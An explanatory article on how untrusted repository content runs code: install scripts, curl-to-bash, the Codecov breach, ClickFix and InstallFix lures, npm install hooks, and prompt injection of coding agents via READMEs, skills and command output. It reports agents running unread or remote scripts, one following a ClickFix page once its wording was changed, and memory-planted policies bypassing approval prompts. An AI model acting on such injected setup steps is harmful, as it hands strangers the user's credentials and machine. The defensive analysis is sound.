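# Install scripts, Workspace Trust and setup instructions from untrusted repositories

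## How a repository gets its instructions carried out

A software repository is a folder of source code and the history of its changes. Most public repositories are on hosting services such as GitHub, where anyone can copy them. A repository usually also holds material that tells people or programs what to do with the code, such as a README file with installation steps, scripts that compile the code, and settings that an editor applies when someone opens the folder. Developers have long run such material from strangers without reading it, and attackers have exploited this habit. Coding agents now do much of this work for developers. A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands to finish a software task. Examples include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The makers of package managers and editors tried out defences against untrusted code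 years before agents appeared, and how well those defences worked is directly relevant to how an agent should treat a repository that nobody has vetted.

### Fetching and running

Copying a repository is close to harmless. The usual command, `git clone`, writes files to disk and, barring a bug in Git itself, executes none of them. A hostile script in the folder has no effect until some program on the machine executes it.

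On an ordinary desktop system, a program runs with the permissions of the account that started it, no matter who wrote the program. A stranger's script can therefore open nearly any file that the developer who runs it can open, without an administrator password. On a working machine, these files include private keys for logging in to servers, access tokens for cloud accounts and the source code of other projects. Many developers also hold a token for publishing packages, the units of reusable code that other people install. A thief with such a token can send a hostile version to everyone who depends on the package, so one careless installation can harm people who never saw the repository. The term "reach" refers to what running code can read, change or contact.

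An agent's commands also run with whatever access its session has. Microsoft warns of this in VS Code's guide to secure development with AI, and adds that credentials apply wherever the tools run, whether on a laptop, a remote host or a cloud machine.

### Two routes through a coding agent

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, describe a coding agent as a language model combined with a harness. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its prompt, runs its commands and enforces approvals. A repository can act through either part, and the two routes call for different defences.

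One route is project configuration, the settings in a repository that an editor or harness applies without the model's involvement. It includes tasks (commands that an editor can run for a project), hooks (commands that a harness runs at set moments, such as before an edit) and definitions of tool servers. A tool server is a helper program that gives the model extra abilities, usually over a standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Its definition is a few lines of text that name a program for the harness to start. Microsoft tells VS Code users to check tasks, hooks and server commands before they trust a project, because the project's servers can then start without another prompt. Claude Code also asks about trust in a new folder, and it has a separate approval prompt for servers in a project's `.mcp.json` file. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a repository whose configuration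 starts a process with the developer's full privileges, without the model calling any tool. Even a perfectly cautious model gives no protection here, because the program can start before the model has read anything.

The other route runs through the model, which reads prose and chooses to act on it. Some of the prose sits in an agent instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that a harness loads into the model's context. According to dos Santos and colleagues, most harnesses load it when a session starts and keep it there throughout. A README normally enters later, when the model opens it. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write the working loop of an agent as two lines, given here in slightly simplified notation:

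Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ; tools)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; machine)

In round i, the model M chooses tools Tᵢ based on its context Cᵢ, which is all the text available to it. The harness runs those tools on the machine and adds the results to the context for the next round. A repository can therefore influence the model's next decision through anything a tool returns, including the text of a README.

Nothing in these two lines marks which text is information and which is instructions. Real systems mark the difference by giving each piece of context a role. OpenAI uses five, ranked from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Training teaches the model to prefer the higher role when instructions conflict. But Li and colleagues studied 12 harnesses and found that they differ in which role they give the same kind of content, so the same instruction file may carry more weight in one product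 than in another.

Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that makes it act on an outsider's wishes instead of its user's. It succeeds only if the model follows the injected text, so training can make it rarer, though no training so far rules it out. Written instructions are a weak defence because they also depend on the model following them. A developer may write in AGENTS.md that the agent must never touch a certain folder, but according to VS Code's guide, such instructions "aren't an enforcement boundary".

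People appear to discuss these files very little. Dos Santos and colleagues collected the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects and traced 383 pull requests (proposals to change a project) that had altered them. Only 17 contained a discussion among people about the file, which is a small number for text that enters every session. But the researchers were looking for complaints about file quality and didn't compare the files with ordinary code, which may also go through without comment, so the count cannot show that instruction files in particular are neglected. They also classed 42% of the files as too long, using a threshold of 200 lines.

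### From clone to first test run

Dos Santos and colleagues print a sample AGENTS.md with three setup commands: `pnpm install`, `pnpm dev` and `pnpm test`. (pnpm is a JavaScript package manager, which downloads the packages a project needs.) Suppose a developer clones an unfamiliar project containing this file, opens the folder in an agent and types "set up this project".

| Step | What happens | Does repository content execute? |
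|---|---|---|
| Clone | Git copies the files to disk | No |
| Open the folder and trust it | The harness or editor starts any programs that project configuration names | Yes, without the model |
| Session starts | The harness puts AGENTS.md into the model's context | No, the model only reads it |
| User makes the request | The model opens the README and any file it points to | No, the model only reads it |
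| `pnpm install` | pnpm downloads packages and runs the project's install hooks, scripts that fire automatically during installation | Yes, after the model's decision |
| `pnpm dev` | pnpm runs the command that the project lists under the name "dev" | Yes, after the model's decision |
| `pnpm test` | The test runner loads the project's settings and test files and runs them | Yes, after the model's decision |

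The three commands at the bottom are the correct ones for thousands of honest projects, but what they do depends on `package.json`, a file in which the project's author lists longer commands under short names. Anyone who approves `pnpm dev` sees only those two words but permits whatever command the author has listed under `dev`. Installation also combines the two routes, because the model decides to install and the package manager then runs the author's scripts automatically, just as a harness starts a tool server. An attacker who controls `package.json` doesn't need prompt injection in the ordinary sense, since a well-behaved model following ordinary instructions will start the hostile code.

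Installation also brings in packages by other authors. Their install hooks may run too, depending on the package manager and its settings, so a developer who trusts one repository can end up trusting code from several hundred strangers.

Command output can also carry instructions. A failing test may print an error message that suggests a command to fix the fault. By the second line of the loop above, the message joins the context, and the model may run the suggested command. Instructions can therefore reach the model even when the README itself is harmless, if the agent follows the README and runs code that prints them.

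### The delegation problem

An agent can simply ignore instructions in much outside material. When summarising an email, for example, it loses nothing by ignoring a request for a password. Setup is harder because a user who asks an agent to follow a README has delegated some authority to that README. An agent that ignored all instructions in files would have to stop before the first installation step, but following them all would give the file's author control of the machine. The agent has to work out how much authority the user meant to delegate, often from a request of a few words, and check each instruction against that.

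Checking whether an instruction is relevant to the user's request catches many malicious instructions, such as a README line telling the agent to send saved passwords to a stranger. It doesn't catch a hostile installation step, because that is the kind of instruction the user asked the agent to follow. A line that an attacker inserts into someone else's web page often clashes with the text around it, but the author of a malicious repository writes both the honest-looking parts and the harmful part, and can make them fit together. The difference between a safe and a harmful installation command may lie entirely in code that neither the user nor the model has looked at.

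OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on which instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules rank highest, followed by instructions from developers and users. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, but someone with authority can delegate it to them, explicitly or implicitly. In OpenAI's example, when a user asks a coding assistant for a new feature, the assistant should act in line with AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments.

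The model has to judge how far this delegated authority extends. It should ignore instructions that plainly have nothing to do with the task and follow those that are plainly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. In the remaining cases it should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed. Running `pnpm install` in an unknown repository doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the user plainly intends it but its risk depends on unread scripts. Asking every time is a poor solution, since OpenAI warns elsewhere in the document that users who are constantly asked for confirmation could learn to approve everything.

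OpenAI also suggests that an AGENTS.md file in the current directory probably deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and that a random web page deserves none. This works for a developer's own project, but after a clone, a stranger's AGENTS.md is in the current directory too. OpenAI does tell the model to consider how much the user knows about the text and controls it, which ought to lower its trust in a fresh clone, but the model would have to infer that the clone is fresh from clues such as the Git history. In one of the document's examples, an attacker has altered a company wiki page to tell readers to switch off two-factor authentication, and the assistant should stop and ask. That case is easier than the README because the planted steps contradict the purpose of a page about security.

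The explicit allowance for delegation dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to it in the summaries of the two later revisions, from December 2025 and August 2026, though both summaries also mention unspecified minor edits.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, bases an instruction's authority on who gives it rather than on the type of message it appears in. It names three "principals" whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool output are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note them and then act on what its principals want. The January 2026 edition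 (Anthropic, 2026) words this rule the same way.

The passage allows Claude to follow AGENTS and README files, though it has no counterpart to OpenAI's sentence about them. If a user asks Claude to follow the README, the user is a principal and the README is information about how to do what they asked. For an honest project, the two approaches should lead to the same commands, but OpenAI lets some authority pass to the file, whereas on Anthropic's account it stays with the user. Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool. That advice is harder to apply during setup, because a reputable package manager or test runner will print text that the repository's author wrote. Askell and Carlsmith also expect to give more detailed guidance on agentic work in future.

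Both documents describe aims for training. Anthropic says in its preface that Claude's behaviour may fall short of these aims, and only experiments can show how often a model follows a harmful setup step. Neither set of rules affects project configuration, which the harness carries out without input from the model.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply whether the program that executes a stranger's code is a shell, a package manager, an editor or an agent.

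A repository's code may run when someone types a command, or when they do something that feels like just looking, such as opening a folder. In the setup example, the triggers include a click on a trust prompt and three decisions by a model. A person who does not know that an action runs code has no reason to inspect the code first.

The decision to allow an agent's action may fall to the user, to the model, or to a second model that reviews the first one's actions. VS Code offers this last option but warns that it can make mistakes. Microsoft advises users to read the actual command, path or address and not to rely on the agent's explanation of it. This is sound advice, but users can learn almost nothing from the command `pnpm dev` about what it will run.

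An approval may permit one run or every later run that matches, and it may apply only to the current version of a file or also to later versions. Trust in a VS Code workspace extends to its tool-server settings, so Microsoft tells users to review other people's changes to them. An approval saved for a session can still apply when the user resumes that session. Permission for Copilot, the assistant built into the editor, to fetch a web address covers contacting the site, and the user gets no separate chance to review the response before the model uses it.

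What the code can reach determines how much harm a wrong answer to the other three questions can do. A sandbox, which confines a command to certain files and network addresses, can keep a hostile install script away from the developer's keys. However, VS Code's sandbox for Copilot allows outbound network traffic by default and can allow access to credentials and developer-tool folders outside the project. It also covers only some processes, so a tool outside it keeps whatever access the session has. A separate working copy of the code, which developers often use to keep an agent's changes apart from their own, does not limit what the agent can do to the rest of the machine.

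## Piping curl into a shell

Many projects give new users a one-line installation command to copy into a terminal. It usually looks like this:

`curl -fsSL https://example.com/install.sh | bash`

`curl` downloads whatever is at a web address, and `bash` is a shell, a program that runs text commands. The vertical bar is a pipe, which feeds the output of the first program into the second. The letters after the hyphen make `curl` stop on an error page, hide its progress bar but still show errors, and follow redirects, as the walk-through *Claude Code Setup* (2026) explains.

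curl and bash start together. curl requests the script and passes each piece to bash as it arrives, and bash runs each complete command before reading the next. Most install scripts detect the operating system, download the actual program and put it in the right folder. When the data runs out, both programs exit.

### How a pipe differs from a saved file

Someone who saves a script before running it can read it first and examine it again if something goes wrong. Piping the script straight into a shell leaves no copy. When the installer for Sandstorm, a self-hosted web application platform, needs administrator rights, it normally reruns the file it was started from with those rights. If the user piped it, there is no file to rerun, so the installer downloads itself again and the administrator account runs whatever the server sends the second time.

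A piped script also starts running before all of it has arrived. If the connection drops, bash has already run the first part, and it may also run a last line that was cut short. A command to delete one folder inside the home directory could lose the end of its path and delete the whole home directory. A September 2025 version of Cursor's installer has a milder fault. It removes the link that starts the program and then creates a new one, so if the download stopped between those two lines, an existing user would be left without a working command. This is unlikely in such a short script.

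Script authors can prevent a partial download from running by putting everything inside a function, a named block of commands that bash executes only when a later line calls it. Sandstorm's installer calls its function on the last line, so a partial download does nothing. Cursor's 2025 script was not wrapped in a function. Wrapping the script still doesn't give the user a copy to inspect, and it doesn't protect against a hostile server, whose owner can write the script however they like.

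A hostile server can also send one script to people who look at it and another to people who run it. A programmer who signs as Phil demonstrated this in 2016 with a server that works by timing:

1. The server sends the opening of a script, which contains a command to wait.
2. It then sends up to 16 blocks of meaningless filler, each about 87 kilobytes, and records how long each one takes to go out.
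3. If bash is executing the script, it stops reading while it waits. The buffers between bash and the server fill up, and the server's sending stalls.
4. If the server sees one gap of more than two seconds and otherwise steady timing, it sends a malicious ending. Without that stall, it sends a harmless one.

Phil's server also checks how the visitor's program identifies itself, and it immediately sends the harmless ending to anything other than curl or the similar tool Wget. A user who opens the address in a browser, or runs curl alone to print the script, therefore sees nothing wrong. In a passage that HulaHoop quoted on the forum of the Whonix operating system, Phil advised saving the script to a file, reviewing that file and then running it.

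### Varda's defence

Kenton Varda, a Sandstorm developer, wrote *Is curl|bash insecure?* (2015) in reply to people who had dismissed Sandstorm as soon as they saw its install line. He argued that the pipe looks alarming because it makes visible a risk that other installation methods share.

A program has the same access as the user who runs it, however it was installed, and most package managers also run a package's scripts with administrator rights. Avoiding the pipe therefore doesn't keep the developer's code away from the user's files if the user then runs the program without a sandbox. Varda recommended that people who wanted more protection use a separate or virtual machine, which helps equally with or without a pipe.

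Varda also argued that the download was as safe as the usual alternatives. It used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and confirms that the reply comes from the named site. Firefox, Chrome and Rust also offered HTTPS downloads, and npm, the main JavaScript package manager, relied on HTTPS alone to protect packages from tampering. The comparison is fair for those examples but less so for signed Linux package repositories, where the package manager automatically checks a signature. HTTPS doesn't detect whether an attacker has altered a file stored on the server.

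Varda accepted this point and announced a signed installer in the same post. A developer makes a signature with a private key that can stay off the web server, and users check it with the matching public key. They must get that key from somewhere an attacker who controls the server can't change. Sandstorm's *Installation and removal* suggests meeting a developer in person or using Keybase, a service that links keys to social media accounts. Verifying the signature this way takes eight steps, which may be why the page lists the pipe as the most common method. The page also offers a simpler alternative, fetching the script from GitHub, which protects users if someone has compromised Sandstorm's download server.

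Reading an install script may achieve little if the same site also supplies the program, because the program can do the harm instead. The programmer Hector Martin made this argument in a later defence of piping, and added that a malicious program could erase the evidence afterwards. But a user who saves the script first can compare it with an independent record before anything runs, which piping doesn't allow. The benefit depends on how many people make the comparison, though one person who does can warn everyone else.

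The argument also depends on the reader having chosen the site. Varda was writing for people who had come to Sandstorm's website and wanted Sandstorm. According to a comment in the installer, users need to trust its authors, who are well known and could easily be arrested if they did anything evil. The pipe adds little risk for someone who has already decided to trust Sandstorm. But a reader who finds an unfamiliar address in a stranger's README hasn't made that decision, and even a reader who meant to visit a trusted site may have landed on a fake install page.

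### The Codecov compromise

Codecov is a service that reports how much of a program's code its tests run. In 2021, many customers sent it their results with a script called the Bash Uploader, which they downloaded from Codecov's website during automated test runs. The servers that run these tests often keep passwords and access tokens in environment variables, named values that a script in the run can read.

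Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the attack to a storage key left in a public Docker image that Codecov published for self-hosting customers. The attacker extracted the key from one of the image's inner layers and used it to change the Bash Uploader in the cloud storage from which customers downloaded it.

The change was a single line that sent the environment variables and the address of the customer's repository to an outside server. The request timed out after half a second and ignored errors, so a failed attempt did not interrupt the test run. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the alterations began on 31 January and ended on 1 April, when the company discovered them. The malicious version was online during 108 periods in those two months, so a customer who inspected the script between them would have found nothing wrong.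 Codecov told its customers on 15 April and advised those who had not checked their downloads to replace all exposed credentials.

A customer exposed the attack by finding that the script's SHA-256 checksum, a short value that changes if the file changes, didn't match the one Codecov published on GitHub. This check worked because the stolen key gave access to the storage but not to the GitHub repository. If the checksum had been in the same storage as the script, the attacker could have changed both. For this reason, Streefkerk (2026), in *The curl | sh install line is a supply-chain decision*, calls a checksum on the same site as the script "theatre" and recommends a signature whose public key reaches the user by another route.

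Codecov admitted that it had not properly documented how to compare the checksums, which may help explain why nobody reported a mismatch for two months. It later released a new uploader, a signed program with a published checksum, and named insecure software distribution as one of its main lessons.

A customer who saved the script and ran it without checking would have lost the same secrets as one who piped it into bash. Some customers never typed a curl command, because they used ready-made components for GitHub, CircleCI and Bitrise that ran the script for them. Reading the script might not have helped much either, since the malicious command was on line 525 and the script was supposed to upload data. The reliable protection was to compare every download with the independent checksum before running it, which a direct pipe into bash makes impossible.

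### When an agent runs the line

A busy developer may not read a script of more than 500 lines. A language model can read it in seconds but doesn't always do so. In one task from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a README told agents to run a script that supposedly installed the project's dependencies. Claude Opus 4.5 and a second model ran the script and did not open it first in any attempt, though the file was already on the machine and one command would have displayed it. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found that models that install a harmful package can detect the attack when asked to look for it, so the failure is partly one of habit.

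The agent also has to read the same copy that it runs. If it opens the address with a web tool, finds the script harmless and then pipes curl into bash, it makes two requests. Phil's server would answer the first with the harmless script and the second with the malicious one. An agent can avoid this trick by saving the script, reading it and running the saved file. Reading the script still reveals little about any program it downloads. Cursor's 2025 installer, for example, unpacked the program without checking a checksum.

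*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven AI applications with instructions to download and run a remote script. Four refused, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Cursor and another coding agent, Cline, obeyed explicit instructions unless the address contained a suspicious name such as attacker.com. This check is weak because an attacker can choose a respectable name. Streefkerk also describes how a faulty redirect on a legitimate site can send curl to another server while the visible address still looks right.

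An agent that refuses every remote script will block many legitimate installations, including those of coding agents. Anthropic's *Advanced setup* recommends a curl-to-bash command for installing Claude Code on macOS and Linux. OpenAI lists a similar command first for Codex CLI, and Cursor's *Installation* gives one for its command-line agent. GitHub offers one for Copilot CLI, including a version that runs as administrator, alongside several package managers. An agent therefore can't treat the command's form alone as evidence of an attack.

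Anthropic provides a signed list of checksums for Claude Code releases from version 2.1.89 onwards. Checking it takes four manual steps, and the list covers the program but not the install script. Someone who pipes the script into bash and then verifies the program has already run the unverified script. Anthropic's signed repositories for Linux package managers avoid this problem because the package manager checks the signature itself. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) examines whether agents pay attention to signatures and similar signals when nobody tells them to.

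An agent also weakens the assumption that the user chose the site. When a developer types "set up this project", the agent may fetch a script from an address chosen by the README's author. Similar instructions also appear in agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched roughly 48,700 skills for risky installation commands, including curl piped into bash. After correcting for false matches, it estimated that about 40 skills had such commands in an installer script and about 910 had them in SKILL.md, the file that the model reads. Many of these commands may install legitimate software. The harness doesn't run installer scripts automatically, but text in SKILL.md enters the model's context and can lead it to run the command.

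A human approval prompt has the same weakness here as with `pnpm dev`, and a saved approval also covers whatever the server sends next time. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) argues that piping curl into a shell persists where no institution controls what software comes in. Organisations with stricter controls either inspect the scripts and keep their own copies of approved versions, run them in disposable environments, or block them. An agent that installs from an approved internal copy doesn't have to trust the address in the README.

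## Pastejacking and ClickFix: commands pasted into a terminal

When a developer copies an install line from a web page, the page can put different text on the clipboard from what appears on the screen. This trick is called pastejacking. Criminals later combined it with a fake error message or human-verification check that persuades the visitor to paste and run the command. The combination, called ClickFix, spread widely from 2024, and researchers have since tried it on AI agents.

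### Pastejacking

The early demonstrations used only HTML and CSS. The page's author puts extra text in the middle of a command and styles it so that readers can't see it. A reader who selects the command with the mouse and copies it also copies the hidden text. Warnings about this trick go back to at least 2008.

In May 2016, the developer Dylan Ayrey published a JavaScript version, which he named pastejacking. In a GitHub post that SecurityWeek quoted, Ayrey explained that a script on a web page can change the clipboard after an event, such as a key press, or a short time later. The reader therefore doesn't need to select any invisible text. In Ayrey's demonstration, someone copies a command that prints "not evil" and pastes one that prints "evil". The pasted command ends with a newline character, so it runs before the reader can look at it. Graham Cluley's *Researcher warns of 'pastejacking'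 hack attacks targeting users' clipboards* explains that a newline has the same effect in a terminal as pressing Enter.

Pasting into a text editor first exposes the swap in most editors, but Ayrey noted that the JavaScript method also makes it easier to insert special characters that can exploit Vim. Saving an install script before running it doesn't help if the page has replaced the command meant to save it.

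### How the lure works

Pastejacking depends on a visitor who already wants to run a command, whereas ClickFix gives the visitor a reason to run one. In *From Clipboard to Compromise*, the security company Proofpoint dates the earliest case it observed to 1 March 2024, when a spam distributor it calls TA571 sent more than 100,000 emails to thousands of organisations. The name ClickFix comes from a separate group of hacked websites that Proofpoint found in mid-April. These sites told visitors to fix a faulty browser update.

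TA571's emails carried an attachment that looked like a Microsoft Word document with an error message about a missing extension. A button labelled "How to fix" copied an encoded command to the clipboard. The page then displayed instructions to open PowerShell, a Windows command line, and right-click in its window. The right-click pasted the command and ran it immediately.

*Think before you Click(Fix)* (Microsoft, 2025) reports that later attackers preferred to send people to a web page through an emailed link, an advertisement or a hacked site. Many of these pages imitate the "Verify you are human" checks of Google and Cloudflare. Ticking the box runs a script that copies the command to the clipboard, and the page presents the remaining steps as part of the check. On Windows, the visitor typically presses the Windows key and R to open the Run dialog, a small box for starting programs, then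 pastes the command and presses Enter. TA571 eventually removed all mention of copying and pasting from its instructions, since the victim doesn't need to know anything is on the clipboard.

The pasted command is usually short and downloads the rest of the attack. In one chain that Proofpoint followed in May 2024, the first script emptied the clipboard and displayed a decoy message. A later script checked the computer's temperature readings and stopped if there were none, because the virtual machines that analysts use often don't provide them. On a real computer, the pasted command could install five families of malware, including one that steals saved data and another that replaces cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard with the attacker's own.

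Email and browser defences mostly look for dangerous files, logins on fake sites or attempts to break into the browser, and the lure needs none of these. An email filter may find only a link to a web page. The browser has no download to block, and the page writes to the clipboard with the same function as an ordinary "copy" button. The user then starts PowerShell, which administrators use every day, so the command looks like a normal request from the account's owner. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Week 8* (2026) that victims in effect authorise their own infection. Security software can still catch the malware once it arrives, but Proofpoint warns that it has trouble inspecting the clipboard.

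### Spread since 2024

State-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran and Russia began using the method in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Proofpoint findings reported in ITPro's *State-sponsored cyber groups are flocking to the 'ClickFix' social engineering technique*. Criminals could also buy software that builds the lure pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attacks Surge 517% in 2025*.

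The 517% in that title comes from ESET, a Slovak security company, which compared its detections in the six months to May 2025 with those in the previous six. ClickFix accounted for nearly 8% of all attacks ESET blocked in the later period, second only to phishing.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gives a much higher figure. ClickFix was the initial access method in 47% of the attacks that Defender Experts, the company's monitoring service, reported to its customers, ahead of phishing at 35%. Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates breaches, attributed only 10% of its cases that year to social engineering and another 6% to phishing. The two teams see different kinds of incidents and classify them differently, so the 47% describes the attacks one service reported, not all break-ins.

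The latest figures suggest that ClickFix is rising again after a decline. ESET (2026) reports that detections rose by 108% between the second half of 2025 and the half-year to May 2026, though they stayed below the early-2025 peak. That count covers only one type of fake verification page. ESET detects other stages of the attack under other names, so it considers the true total higher. Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026) still names ClickFix as one of the reasons people remain a heavily exploited entry point for attackers.

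### Fake install pages for coding agents

In March 2026, Push Security described a ClickFix variant it named InstallFix. Ordinary ClickFix relies on a fake problem, but InstallFix targets people already looking for an installation command. Attackers copied Anthropic's installation page for Claude Code, put the copy at a similar-looking address and paid Google to show it above the real results. According to Help Net Security's *Fake Claude Code install pages highlight rise of "InstallFix" attacks*, every link on the copy led to the genuine Anthropic site, and only the installation commands were different.

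Cohen (2026), in a report for the security company Pillar, found that the false command installed Amatera Stealer, which steals information. The campaign partly targeted "vibe coders", people who have AI write their software and may know little about terminals. It mainly targeted Macs, but Cohen also saw a Windows version. A month after Push Security's report, Expel's *InstallFix* called fake Claude Code pages commonplace.

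These pages work well because Anthropic's real instructions also recommend piping a script into bash, so a rule against pasting commands from the web would block the real installation too. Cohen notes that the fake command was scrambled to hide what it does, so a reader who knew the real one might notice the difference. Someone installing the tool for the first time can judge the page only by its web address.

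The web address isn't always a reliable sign either. In what ESET calls AI-fix, attackers publish false troubleshooting guides through the page-sharing features of AI services, including Anthropic's Artifacts and Microsoft's Copilot Pages. The guides appear on the AI company's real domain, and readers may mistake them for an AI system's advice. ESET found that the commands in these guides start the same infection chain as those on older ClickFix pages.

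### Paste warnings and other countermeasures

Many terminals support bracketed paste, which puts a marker before and after pasted text so the shell can distinguish it from typed text. The shell then treats a newline in the text as part of the paste and waits for the user to press Enter, which stops the automatic execution in Ayrey's demonstration. An attacker can bypass this protection by including the closing marker in the pasted text, unless the terminal removes such markers. Bracketed paste does little against ClickFix, because the page's instructions include pressing Enter.

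Windows Terminal, Microsoft's newer terminal program, warns users when they paste text containing a line break. A command without a line break doesn't trigger the warning. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) points out that this protection still relies on users having some idea that they might be under attack. A victim who believes the paste is part of a security check may click through the warning as another step in that check.

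Some indirect evidence suggests that the warning works. Early lures sent people to a terminal or PowerShell, while later ones favoured the Run dialog, and Microsoft suggests that the multi-line warnings may have put victims off. But attackers had other reasons to switch. By Proofpoint's count, using the Run dialog takes only four clicks or key combinations, and Microsoft believes attackers also expect that most people don't know what the dialog is for. Even if the warning did deter victims, attackers could still get them to paste commands into the Run dialog. Microsoft did not publish how many people cancelled after seeing the warning.

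Chrome and Firefox have a similar barrier in their developer consoles, where programmers can run JavaScript inside the current page. A user who tries to paste code there may first have to type "allow pasting". The barrier is meant to stop scams that get people to run code against a website where they are logged in. It has no effect on a terminal or the Run dialog, and a scammer can tell the victim to type the phrase.

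Apple recently added a paste warning to Terminal on macOS, where fake install pages often send Mac users. The warning gives users a chance to stop, but like the Windows warning, it can't protect someone who is determined to continue. There seem to be no public figures on how often people stop. Attackers were still targeting Macs in August 2026, when Microsoft (2026) described a ClickFix campaign that used a large group of look-alike domains to spread Mac malware.

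Some measures don't rely on the user noticing anything. Recorded Future (2026) recommends that organisations switch off the Run dialog and limit what PowerShell scripts can do, and Microsoft gives similar advice. An accountant may not need the Run dialog, but developers need a terminal, so for them it is more useful to limit what a pasted command can reach.

### The same lure aimed at agents

Most coding agents send commands to a shell without using the clipboard, so a script that replaces the clipboard's contents can't change them, and the terminal's paste warning never appears. The agent may still take a malicious command from the page's text. A computer-use agent is more like a human victim because it views screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard.

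Embrace the Red's *AI ClickFix* (2025) tested such an agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in May 2025. The test page had a button that copied a download-and-run command. Its instructions showed a picture of the terminal icon to find and click, then listed the keys to press to paste and run the command. The agent followed them, and the researcher reported that it rarely refused. A simpler version, which displayed the command as text and asked the agent to type it, also worked well.

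The remaining refusals almost disappeared when the researcher changed the question "Are you a Human?" to "Are you a Computer?" and the button label from "Begin Validation" to "Show Instructions". The researcher thinks Claude had probably learned to hand human-verification checks over to its user, and the new wording no longer looked like such a check. If so, the earlier refusals had little to do with the danger of the command.

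The post doesn't give success rates, and the model tested is now several generations old, so the results can't show how often current agents would fail. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the test as a case study. PromptRiskDB, which republishes the catalogue, rates the technique as demonstrated and lists no defences against it.

A page can also show an agent a different lure from the one its user sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *"PromptFix" Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* describes PromptFix, a prompt injection in which the security company Guardio put instructions for the agent in an invisible text box, so a user watching the page would have no reason to step in.

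A site can also do the opposite of Phil's server, which hid its malicious script from browsers. The Mac campaign that Microsoft described in August 2026 checks each visitor's browser and shows the lure mainly to what look like genuine Mac browsers, which hides it from many automated scanners. An agent that checks such a page for a developer with a simple web tool may therefore see a harmless version.

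### Prerequisites in agent skills

An agent skill can deliver the same lure without a web page. A "Prerequisites" section in its instructions may say that the skill won't work until someone installs a helper program with a given command. The missing program serves as the false error, and the command is the supposed fix. If the text addresses the agent, the agent may run the command itself. If it addresses the user, the agent may pass the request on, and the user may trust it more because it comes from their own assistant.

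Between March and May 2026, ESET scanned about 900,000 skills and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious, or roughly one in 300. It classed over 25,000 as suspicious. Of the skills it selected for closer analysis, 31% downloaded third-party tools and 31% used obfuscation or other methods that hid what they did. ESET notes that downloading tools is often legitimate and that the risk lies in certain combinations, such as running commands or handling passwords for no clear purpose.

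Not all of the 3,000 blocked skills used false prerequisites or were confirmed to steal anything. One evaluated videos with Google's Gemini and read the user's access key from a settings file. ESET was concerned that the author could later change the instructions to send that key elsewhere. ESET also warns that attackers could easily rewrite the AI-fix guides, which currently address people, so that agents carry out the steps automatically.

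### A person's hesitation and an agent's

Proofpoint notes that a victim who sees strange code in the Run dialog may press Cancel. Attackers work hard to prevent this. Some commands end with a line such as "I am not a robot", apparently to make the pasted text look like part of the verification check. SC Media's *New ClickFix attacks feature 'self-infection' videos* describes a lure, found by Push Security, that had an instruction video and a counter of recently verified users.

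Unlike most people, an agent can read an encoded command, and it has no reason to be embarrassed about asking for help. But it may treat the page's request as a normal part of its task, as the agent in the May 2025 test did. An attacker can also try different wordings on a private copy of the agent until one works, then use that wording against everyone who runs that agent. Attackers can't rehearse this way on human victims, who also vary more.

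Asking the user to approve the command restores the chance that a person will hesitate, but the user may know less about the page than the agent does. Microsoft (2026), in a guide to its latest *Digital Defense Report*, says its red team, which tests systems by attacking them, saw approval prompts ignored. In other tests, attackers bypassed the prompt by planting a false policy in an agent's memory.

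## npm install hooks, from default-on to default-off

ClickFix works only if a person or an agent runs the attacker's command. Attackers who published an npm package could leave that step to the package manager, because until July 2026 `npm install` automatically ran scripts from every package it installed.

### What the scripts do

npm gives some of the script names in `package.json` a special meaning. As npm's *scripts* explains, `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` run in that order during installation. Authors use `prepare` for work that must happen before anyone uses the package, such as translating TypeScript into JavaScript. npm normally runs `prepare` before publication, but also when someone types `npm install` in a project's own folder or installs a package straight from a Git repository. It passes each script to the system's shell, so a script can start any program on the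 machine.

Most packages contain only JavaScript and need no further work after the download. Some also contain C or C++ code, for example to process images quickly, which must be compiled for the user's processor and operating system. These packages usually have a `binding.gyp` file, which describes the build for a tool named node-gyp. If a package has this file but no `install` or `preinstall` script, npm runs node-gyp by default. According to npm's documentation, compiling code on the target machine is the only valid use of those two scripts.

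Transitive dependencies, the packages a project's own dependencies need, can have install scripts too. npm's *Make install scripts opt-in*, the design document for the later change of default, points out that these scripts run even if the project never uses the package. A developer who mistypes `canvas` as `canvsa` could run a stranger's script before noticing the error. An attacker can also add a dependency through a pull request that changes `package-lock.json`, which records the exact version of every package. GitHub hides large changes to that file by default, and few reviewers read them carefully.

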